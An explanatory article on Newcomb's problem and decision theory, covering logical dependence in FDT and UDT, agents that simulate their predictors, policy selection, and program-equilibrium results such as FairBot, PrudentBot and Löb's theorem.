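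Demski also suggests that there might be a small logical dependence even here. Perhaps 10% of Scots heard a certain fairy tale as children, and it affects how they reason about the game. If a player who heard the tale reasoned differently, the others who heard it might too. That could change what most Scots do, and therefore the forecast. With the usual prizes, a chance of just over 1 in 1,000 that this happens would be enough for FDT to recommend taking one box.

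MacAskill objects that if we gradually turned something like a lesion into a predictor, FDT's advice would suddenly switch at some point. Vaniver, a commenter, replied that many ordinary decisions also switch suddenly. If the price of one hotel rises slowly, at some point we switch to another. This is a good reply if dependence comes in degrees, because D can then rise smoothly and the advice changes when D passes 0.001. But if two processes either compute the same function or don't, D would jump, and the objection would stand.

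Wei Dai, who proposed *updateless decision theory* (UDT), a forerunner of FDT, argued for a measure of this kind in the comments on *Omega lies*. A CDT agent needs some way to find copies of itself before it can use the simulation argument for taking one box. Dai asked why a simulation should count as a copy when a prediction doesn't, and whether imprecise or encrypted simulations count. A UDT agent instead estimates how strongly its decision is *logically correlated* with other things, using the probability of each outcome given each decision. A certified shortcut can then be as strongly correlated with the decision as an exact simulation, and an unreliable shortcut less strongly.

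Someone objected that nobody knows how to build the part that would estimate these correlations. Dai replied that every agent needs a way to handle uncertainty about mathematics, for example when deciding whether to spend resources looking for a faster algorithm. CDT would also need a way to find copies.

An estimator can also mislead an agent even if all its confident claims are true, as a comment on Slepnev's post shows. Suppose a game pays $1,000 for act 1 and $5 for act 2. The estimator is 99% sure that "if the agent takes act 1, it gets $1" and 99% sure that "if the agent takes act 2, it gets $5". The agent takes act 2 and gets $5. The second statement is true, and so is the first, because the agent didn't take act 1. The estimator must therefore also be right about what would have happened if the agent had taken the act it rejected.

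The other difficulty is that EDT already uses probabilities given each decision. An FDT agent needs to count the predictor's shortcut, but not the smoking lesion, as depending on its decision. Demski admits that logical induction has so far produced only a version that is closer in spirit to EDT and behaves like FDT in some problems but not in general.

### What each theory advises

The table covers cases where the agent knows which method the predictor used and the forecasts are accurate enough for EDT to recommend taking one box in the standard calculation. In the first column, the predictor runs a single simulation.

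| | Simulation | Certified shortcut | Statistical guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | One box (disputed) | Both boxes | Both boxes |
| EDT | One box | One box | One box (disputed) |
| FDT | One box | One box (disputed) | Both boxes (disputed) |

When the predictor simulates the agent, CDT recommends taking one box only if the agent thinks it might be the simulated player and cares how much money the real player gets.

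When the predictor makes a statistical guess, EDT's advice depends on what the agent knows about itself. In the *tickle defence*, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to the philosopher Ellery Eells, the agent notices its inclination before it chooses. If the statistics predict choices only through that inclination, the choice itself gives no further evidence about what is in the box, and EDT recommends taking both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this defence can produce a version of EDT that takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem generally. The defence is less convincing against a certified shortcut, because the shortcut gives the agent's final output. An agent that felt inclined to take both boxes but finally took one would still find the million.

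Hoang (2020) shows in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* that the agent has a reason to take one box only if the predictor also knows something about the agent that the agent doesn't. In his version, the predictor has all the agent's data and more, and the probability that it fills the box equals its estimate of the probability that the agent will take one box. If the extra data don't change that estimate, the agent can work it out, so the agent's choice is no evidence about the box and the agent should take both boxes.

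With the usual prizes, it can be worth taking one box even if the predictor knows only slightly more than the agent. Suppose the agent thinks it is equally likely to take one box or both, and that the predictor's estimate is equally likely to be 48% or 52%. The probability of a full box is then 50.08% if the agent takes one box and 49.92% if it takes both. That difference is worth $1,600, which is more than the $1,000 in the second box, so the agent should take one box. With estimates of 49% and 51%, the difference is worth only $400, so the agent should take both.

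If the predictor used a certified shortcut, one proven to give the same output as the agent's program, FDT recommends one box only if the agent still assumes the two outputs match when it imagines a different output. The proof-searching agent does this without a general theory of impossible suppositions, but Schwarz and MacAskill argue that FDT gives no definite advice until it has one. When the predictor made a statistical guess, FDT recommends both boxes if the statistics would be the same whatever the agent's function output. Demski's fairy tale shows how the statistics might depend on that output, but there is no agreed way to measure how much.

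## What happens when the agent can also predict the predictor?

In the cases so far, the agent may know which method the predictor used, but it doesn't know the forecast. An agent with the predictor's code and enough computing power could work out the forecast before choosing. Prediction can then fail because the two programs simulate each other forever, or because the agent learns the forecast and does the opposite.

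### Endless simulation and defiance

Suppose the predictor simulates the agent step by step, and the agent simulates the predictor step by step before it chooses. The predictor then has to simulate the agent's simulation of the predictor, which contains another simulation of the agent, and so on. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes this as an infinite regress. Neither run can end, because each contains all of the other, so each would have to be longer than the other.

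A time limit ends the regress but doesn't produce a good forecast. Suppose the predictor gives up after 1,000 steps and leaves the box empty. An agent that can run for a million steps simulates the predictor, finds that it gives up, and takes both boxes for $1,000.

The argument about running times rules out only mutual simulation. A predictor that uses a shortcut can finish in fewer steps than the agent, even if the agent fully simulates the predictor.

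For defiance, one simulation is enough. The agent runs the predictor, learns the forecast and does the opposite, so the forecast is wrong whatever it was. It is a version of the contrarian from the time hierarchy theorem, aimed at one particular program. No predictor can therefore be right about every agent that has time to run it. Whether it can be right about a given agent depends on how that agent responds to the forecast:

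| What the agent does when it learns the forecast | Forecasts that would come true |
|---|---|
| Takes one box either way | "One box" |
| Takes both boxes either way | "Both boxes" |
| Does what the predictor forecast | Either |
| Does the opposite | Neither |

Barasz and colleagues object to an earlier proposal that predictors look for a forecast that would come true if they made it. They point out that many interesting cases have several such forecasts or none.

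An agent that wants money has no reason to do the opposite of the forecast. If it learns that the opaque box is empty, defying the forecast means taking only that box and leaving $1,000 behind. The agent is more likely to take both boxes whatever it learns, and a predictor can easily foresee that.

### Agent simulates predictor

Gary Drescher described a version of Newcomb's game in which this problem occurs, and Slepnev wrote it up in 2011 as *agent simulates predictor*. The agent follows UDT, Wei Dai's forerunner of FDT, and has enough computing power to run the predictor in full. The predictor has much less computing power and doesn't simulate the agent, but it understands the agent's decision theory and knows how much computing the agent can do.

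1. The agent runs the predictor and learns the forecast.
2. The forecast now has a probability of 1, and this stays the same whichever act the agent considers.
3. With the contents of the opaque box fixed, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.
4. The predictor follows this reasoning in outline, concludes that the agent will take both boxes, and leaves the opaque box empty.

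The agent gets $1,000. The predictor's forecast was right, and so was the agent's simulation of the predictor. If the agent had been too weak to run the predictor but had known the predictor was reliable, the same theory would have led the agent to take one box and win $1,000,000.

The predictor in this game doesn't work out what the agent's simulation will show. It doesn't need to, because the agent would take both boxes either way.

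The set-up is consistent, since the predictor expects the agent to take both boxes and the agent does. One commenter thought it contradicted itself, because it assumes both that the predictor foresees the agent's decision and that the simulated predictor does the same thing whatever the agent decides. This objection works better as a criticism of the agent, which treats the forecast as fixed although the predictor derived it from the way the agent decides.

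### Which player has the stronger axioms?

Two formal versions of the game, in which both players search for proofs, help explain when extra computing power hurts. They use two systems of axioms. *Peano arithmetic* (PA) is a standard system for the whole numbers, and *ZFC* is the standard system for set theory, on which one can build almost all of mathematics. ZFC is stronger and can prove that PA is *sound*, meaning that everything PA proves is true. PA can't prove this about itself.

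Both versions rely on a lemma. Take a program that always outputs either "one box" or "both boxes", and suppose ZFC has a short proof that it stops within N steps. Then ZFC also has a short proof that the program outputs "one box" exactly when PA can prove that it does:

- If PA proves that the output is "one box", then it is, because PA is sound.
- If the output is "one box", PA can prove this by writing out the whole run.

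A PA proof that writes out a long run is enormous. But in ZFC, one general argument about runs is enough to prove that such a proof exists. The length of the ZFC proof grows roughly with the number of digits in N, the number of steps, so it is only slightly longer for a trillion steps than for a thousand.

Suppose first that the agent has the stronger axioms. The predictor goes through all proofs in PA until it finds one that the agent will take one box, in which case it fills the opaque box, or one that the agent will take both, in which case it leaves the opaque box empty. The agent searches all ZFC proofs up to a certain length for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000. If it finds none, it searches them again for $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally $0. As soon as it finds a proof, it performs that act.

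By the lemma, ZFC has a short proof that the agent takes one box exactly when PA proves that it does, which is exactly when the predictor fills the box. The agent's search for a proof that some act leads to $1,001,000 fails. If it found one, it would perform that act and get a smaller amount, so ZFC would have proved something false. The next search finds a proof that taking one box leads to $1,000,000, and the agent takes one box. Since the agent's run is finite, writing it out gives a PA proof that the agent takes one box. The predictor finds that proof and fills the box.

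Now swap the two proof systems. The predictor searches ZFC proofs up to a fixed length, and the agent searches PA with no limit. (This agent is an idealisation, because an unlimited search that finds nothing never ends.) The agent can now prove what the predictor does by writing out its run. There are two possibilities:

- If the predictor fills the box, PA proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000. The agent finds this proof in its first search and takes both.
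- If the predictor leaves the box empty, the best result the agent can prove is that taking both boxes leads to $1,000, so it takes both.

The agent takes both boxes either way. This has a short proof in ZFC, so the predictor finds it within its limit and leaves the box empty.

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it proves that the forecast will match its choice without learning the forecast, so both acts remain open. If it has the unlimited search instead, it learns the forecast and has only to decide whether to take the $1,000.

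Perhaps the agent that searches PA should take both boxes, since it can't prove that ZFC is consistent and so has no proof that the predictor is reliable. But its reasoning is lopsided. It proves that taking one box leads to $0 and never proves that doing so leads to $1,000,000, although the same predictor would reward an agent whose code just outputs "one box".

### Deciding before the forecast is known

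The agent could avoid the problem by deciding early. Suppose the predictor can think for a million steps and the agent for a trillion. If the agent stops after a thousand steps, it may only have had time to work out that if it takes one box now, the predictor will find a short proof that it does. It then takes one box and gets the million dollars. But an agent that always stopped this early would do badly in games that require more thinking.

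*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (Demski, 2017) explores a more flexible approach, in which the agent chooses a policy early and uses its later knowledge only to carry it out. A *policy* is a rule for what to do given what the agent learns, like the four ways of responding to a forecast in the table above. Demski's agents use logical induction. It simulates a market where programs bet on mathematical statements, and uses the prices as probabilities. The prices improve as the market runs. At an early stage, the agent might already be able to tell from them that predictors of this kind are usually right, but not yet what this one has forecast.

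Suppose an agent compares the four policies at that stage, against a predictor that leaves the box empty unless it can establish that the agent will take one box. Always taking one box is worth $1,000,000, and always taking both is worth $1,000. Doing what the predictor forecast is worth either amount, depending on the forecast. Doing the opposite is worth nothing, because the predictor can't establish that such an agent will take one box. The agent therefore chooses the policy of always taking one box, and learning the forecast later doesn't change what it does.

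It is hard to choose when the agent should fix its policy. If it does so too early, the market's prices are still chaotic. If it waits too long, the prices already reflect the forecast, and taking one box looks $1,000 worse than taking both. Demski leaves open whether there is a principled way to find a moment in between.

An agent that searches for proofs may have no suitable moment to act. It has to act early enough for the predictor to prove what it does, but late enough to have proved that the predictor's conclusions are correct. Löb's theorem, explained below, limits how far a proof system can prove its own conclusions correct, so the agent is unlikely to meet both conditions. An agent that uses probabilities has an easier task, because it can come to trust a stronger system after seeing that the system's conclusions keep turning out right.

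There are also far too many policies to compare. An agent that might learn the answers to ten yes-or-no questions has 1,024 possible situations to plan for, and if it can choose between two acts in each, it has 2^1,024 policies. *Predictable Exploration*, another post where Demski discusses the idea, suggests that an agent could gain a lot by making policies about only a few key beliefs, though it isn't clear how to represent them sensibly. In Newcomb's game, the forecast is the only belief that matters, so four policies are enough.

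An agent might also learn from experience when to decide early. It could spend the first part of its thinking time on small practice games and notice that it wins more in some of them when it decides quickly. If it notices this only after the predictor has stopped trying to follow it, taking both boxes may be its best remaining option.

### Ignoring the simulation

Another response is to let the agent run the predictor but ignore the result. In the discussion of Slepnev's post, someone suggested that the agent might prove that relying on a very long proof can never earn it more than $1,000. The reply was that finding such a proof is harmless unless the agent acts on it, but that the decision theories under discussion gave the agent no way to ignore a proof it had found.

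An agent built to ignore forecasts would do well in this game if the predictor could tell from its code that it ignores them. But the agent also has to know when to ignore what it learns. Suppose a machine fills the opaque box if the box's serial number is even, and the agent can work out whether the box is full. It should take both boxes, because the serial number doesn't depend on its choice. To distinguish the serial-number game from Newcomb's, the agent needs a test for logical dependence, and nobody has a general one.

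An agent that ignores forecasts will also sometimes take only the opaque box while knowing it is empty. With a predictor that is right 99% of the time, this happens in one game out of 100. MacAskill's objection to FDT's advice about the bomb applies here too, although the agent loses $1,000 rather than its life.

### Is the problem fair?

Some people think the game itself is at fault. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* page lists a post whose title is a question about whether the problem is "fair". Daniel Filan (2026), in an interview titled *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, gives a clear example of an unfair problem. Someone works out which decision theory you follow, punches you if it is one particular theory, and gives you $1 million otherwise. Oesterheld, who studies games between programs, replies that the outcome should depend on what an agent does and not on which theory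 it follows, though he doesn't think this is enough to make a problem fair.

By that standard, the problem is largely fair to the agent that simulates the predictor. The predictor leaves the box empty because the agent will take both boxes, and it would have filled the box for an agent it could tell would take only one.

The game may still be unfair to other agents. Suppose two agents both take one box, one by following a short rule and the other after computing a billion hashes that do affect its choice. A predictor with little computing power can predict the first agent's choice but not the second's, so the agents may win different amounts despite making the same choice. The game rewards agents for being predictable as well as for taking one box. The hashing agent is unlucky, but that doesn't excuse an agent that could have been predictable and took both boxes.

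### The player who writes 9

*Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post, discusses a game in which both players want money, unlike Newcomb's game, where the predictor has no interests of its own. Soares and Fallenstein described the game in 2015 and credited it to Slepnev. A human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

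The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor. The human reasons that if they write 9, the agent will foresee it and write 1, because anything higher would leave it with nothing. So the human writes 9, the agent writes 1, and the better predictor gets $1. (Writing 10 would be riskier. The agent would then get nothing whatever it wrote, so it would have no reason to write 0.)

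Some commenters pointed out that the human also predicts correctly. The human uses a shortcut, because knowing that the agent will choose the best response to whatever it foresees is enough to predict how it will respond to a 9.

The post also considers a smaller version, in which the numbers must add up to 3 or less. If we leave out 0 and 3, the payoffs are as follows, with the weaker player's first:

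| | Predictor writes 1 | Predictor writes 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker player writes 1 | $1, $1 | $1, $2 |
| Weaker player writes 2 | $2, $1 | $0, $0 |

Writing 1 always gets the weaker player $1. Writing 2 gets $2 if the predictor foresees it and writes 1, and nothing if the predictor wrongly expects a 1 and writes 2. If the predictor is right with probability p, writing 2 earns 2p dollars on average, which is more than $1 whenever p is above ½. So even a mediocre predictor can end up worse off because it can predict.

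Commenters compared this to Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. One wrote that if you play Chicken against God, God loses, because he foresees that you won't swerve and so has to swerve himself. Another pointed out that a car with a rock on its accelerator would also win. In both cases, swerving is in effect not an option for the less capable player, so the other player has to swerve.

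One commenter asked why the UDT agent doesn't turn itself into an agent that always writes 9. If the human found out in time, they would have to write 1, but if the human was equally determined to write 9, both would get nothing. Committing to a policy early is safe in Newcomb's game because the predictor has nothing to gain by holding out, but it can be disastrous against a player with its own interests if both commit early.

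### Simulations that end by chance

Some programs can predict each other without endless simulation. Researchers have studied them in a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player submits a program that can read the other program's code before choosing. Each program is both agent and predictor. If both cooperate, they get 2 points each, and if both defect, they get 1 each. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

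The simplest program that can secure cooperation checks whether the other program's code is identical to its own. If so, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. Two copies of this program cooperate, and neither player could do better by submitting something else. This requires no simulation, but as Oesterheld told Filan, an extra space in one player's code is enough to make both programs defect.

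*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program, called *ε-grounded*, that doesn't depend on such details. With a small probability ε, it cooperates. Otherwise, it runs the other program to find out how that program would play against it, then makes the same move.

When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which may simulate the first, and so on. At each level there is a chance of ε that the program cooperates without simulating anything. That ends the chain, and every program above it copies the cooperation, so both players always cooperate. Each call leads on average to 1 − ε further calls, as *A failed solution to open-source game theory* points out, so the average number of calls is

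1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε.

With ε at 1%, this is 100 calls. The chain exceeds 500 calls in only about one in 150 games.

Opponents gain nothing by defecting. If the other program cooperates with probability q, the ε-grounded program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. Its cooperation is worth 2 points to the opponent, and the opponent gives up 1 point when it cooperates itself. The opponent's average score is therefore

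1 + 2(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)q.

As long as ε is below ½, this is highest when q is 1. With ε at 1%, a program that always defects scores 1.02 on average, and one that always cooperates scores 2.

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded program to *tit for tat*, a strategy for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Each level of simulation corresponds to a round.

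The method fails with more players. A program that simulates two others makes 2(1 − ε) further calls on average. If ε is 1%, that is 1.98, so the tenth level of simulation contains over 900 calls on average, and the number keeps growing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls this a "hydra of simulations". The average total is finite only if ε is above ½, and the program would then cooperate unconditionally more than half the time.

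A predictor in Newcomb's game could use the same trick, filling the opaque box without simulating the agent in 1% of games and simulating the agent in the rest. The predictor would then finish running even if the agent simulates it in turn. But an agent that takes both boxes whatever it learns would still find the opaque box empty 99% of the time.

### Cooperation by proof

Programs can also predict each other by reasoning about code. Barasz and colleagues study *FairBot*, a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its proof system is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

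When two FairBots meet, they cooperate, as Slepnev was the first to prove. One might expect them to defect, because each seems to wait for a proof that the other will cooperate, so both searches would fail. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and that without hints they all got it wrong at first, as he had himself.

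The proof uses *Löb's theorem*. Suppose a system such as PA can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" for some statement P. By the theorem, the system can then prove P.

This is surprising because the assumption seems so weak. Critch uses the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. If PA could prove the seemingly safe claim that the hypothesis is true if it is provable, then PA could also prove the hypothesis itself, even if it is false. In general, PA can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true" only for statements it can already prove. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is a special case. If PA could prove that it never proves a contradiction, Löb's theorem would imply that it does prove one.

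Barasz and colleagues give the proof for two FairBots with different code, so it doesn't depend on the programs being identical. Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If B is provable, then A is true, because the first FairBot cooperates when it finds a proof of B. In the same way, if A is provable, then B is true.
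2. So if A and B are both provable, they are both true.
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true.
5. PA can prove line 4, because lines 1 to 3 rely only on the two programs' code and elementary logic.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA can therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot finds its proof, and both cooperate.

The proof of Löb's theorem shows how this avoids an endless regress. It uses a sentence S, constructed by a standard method in logic, that refers to itself: "If S is provable, then both programs cooperate." Suppose S is provable. A proof can be checked, so it is also provable that S is provable. Together with S, this proves that both programs cooperate. By line 4 above, they then cooperate. So if S is provable, both programs cooperate. This is S itself, so we have proved S, and since S is provable, both programs cooperate. All of this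 reasoning can be written as a finite proof in PA, and no line of that proof contains a run of either program.

FairBot as described searches through proofs of every length, which no real program can do. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for programs that search only proofs of up to k characters. Two such programs defect against each other if k is too small, but cooperate once k is large enough. They can have different limits and very different code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other cooperates. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) later used the proof checker Lean 4 to verify results about such programs.

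Löb's theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, consider a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. Two copies of it defect against each other when their search limit is large, even though the program seems friendlier than FairBot. A proof that both defect would make both defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

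FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 points where it could have had 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it also finds a proof that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. It looks for this proof in PA with an added axiom stating that PA is consistent. Without that axiom, PrudentBot couldn't prove that FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because an inconsistent PA could prove anything, and FairBot would then cooperate. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, and defects against programs that always cooperate.

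Proof and simulation suit different opponents. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about a program that is hard to interpret, such as a large neural network, but one can still simulate it. Proof-based programs would also need an enormous amount of computation if they searched blindly for proofs. Barasz and colleagues say their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

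A proof-based program and an ε-grounded one can also cooperate with each other. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) discusses this case. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof that the ε-grounded program is certain to cooperate. The ε-grounded program either cooperates outright or copies FairBot, so if such a proof exists, it is certain to cooperate. This implication has the form that Löb's theorem requires, so the proof exists and both programs cooperate.

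Similar reasoning works in Newcomb's game. Suppose the predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take only that box, and the agent takes only that box if it finds a proof that it is full. With large enough search limits, both find their proofs, and the agent gets $1,000,000. Like the agent that simulates the predictor, this agent knows the forecast before it chooses, but it does what the predictor forecast. Either forecast would come true for such an agent. Löb's theorem makes "one box" the outcome because both programs search for a proof of it. Suppose instead that the predictor filled the box unless it found a proof of two-boxing, and the agent took one box unless it found a proof that the box was empty. By the same theorem, the agent would then get $1,000.
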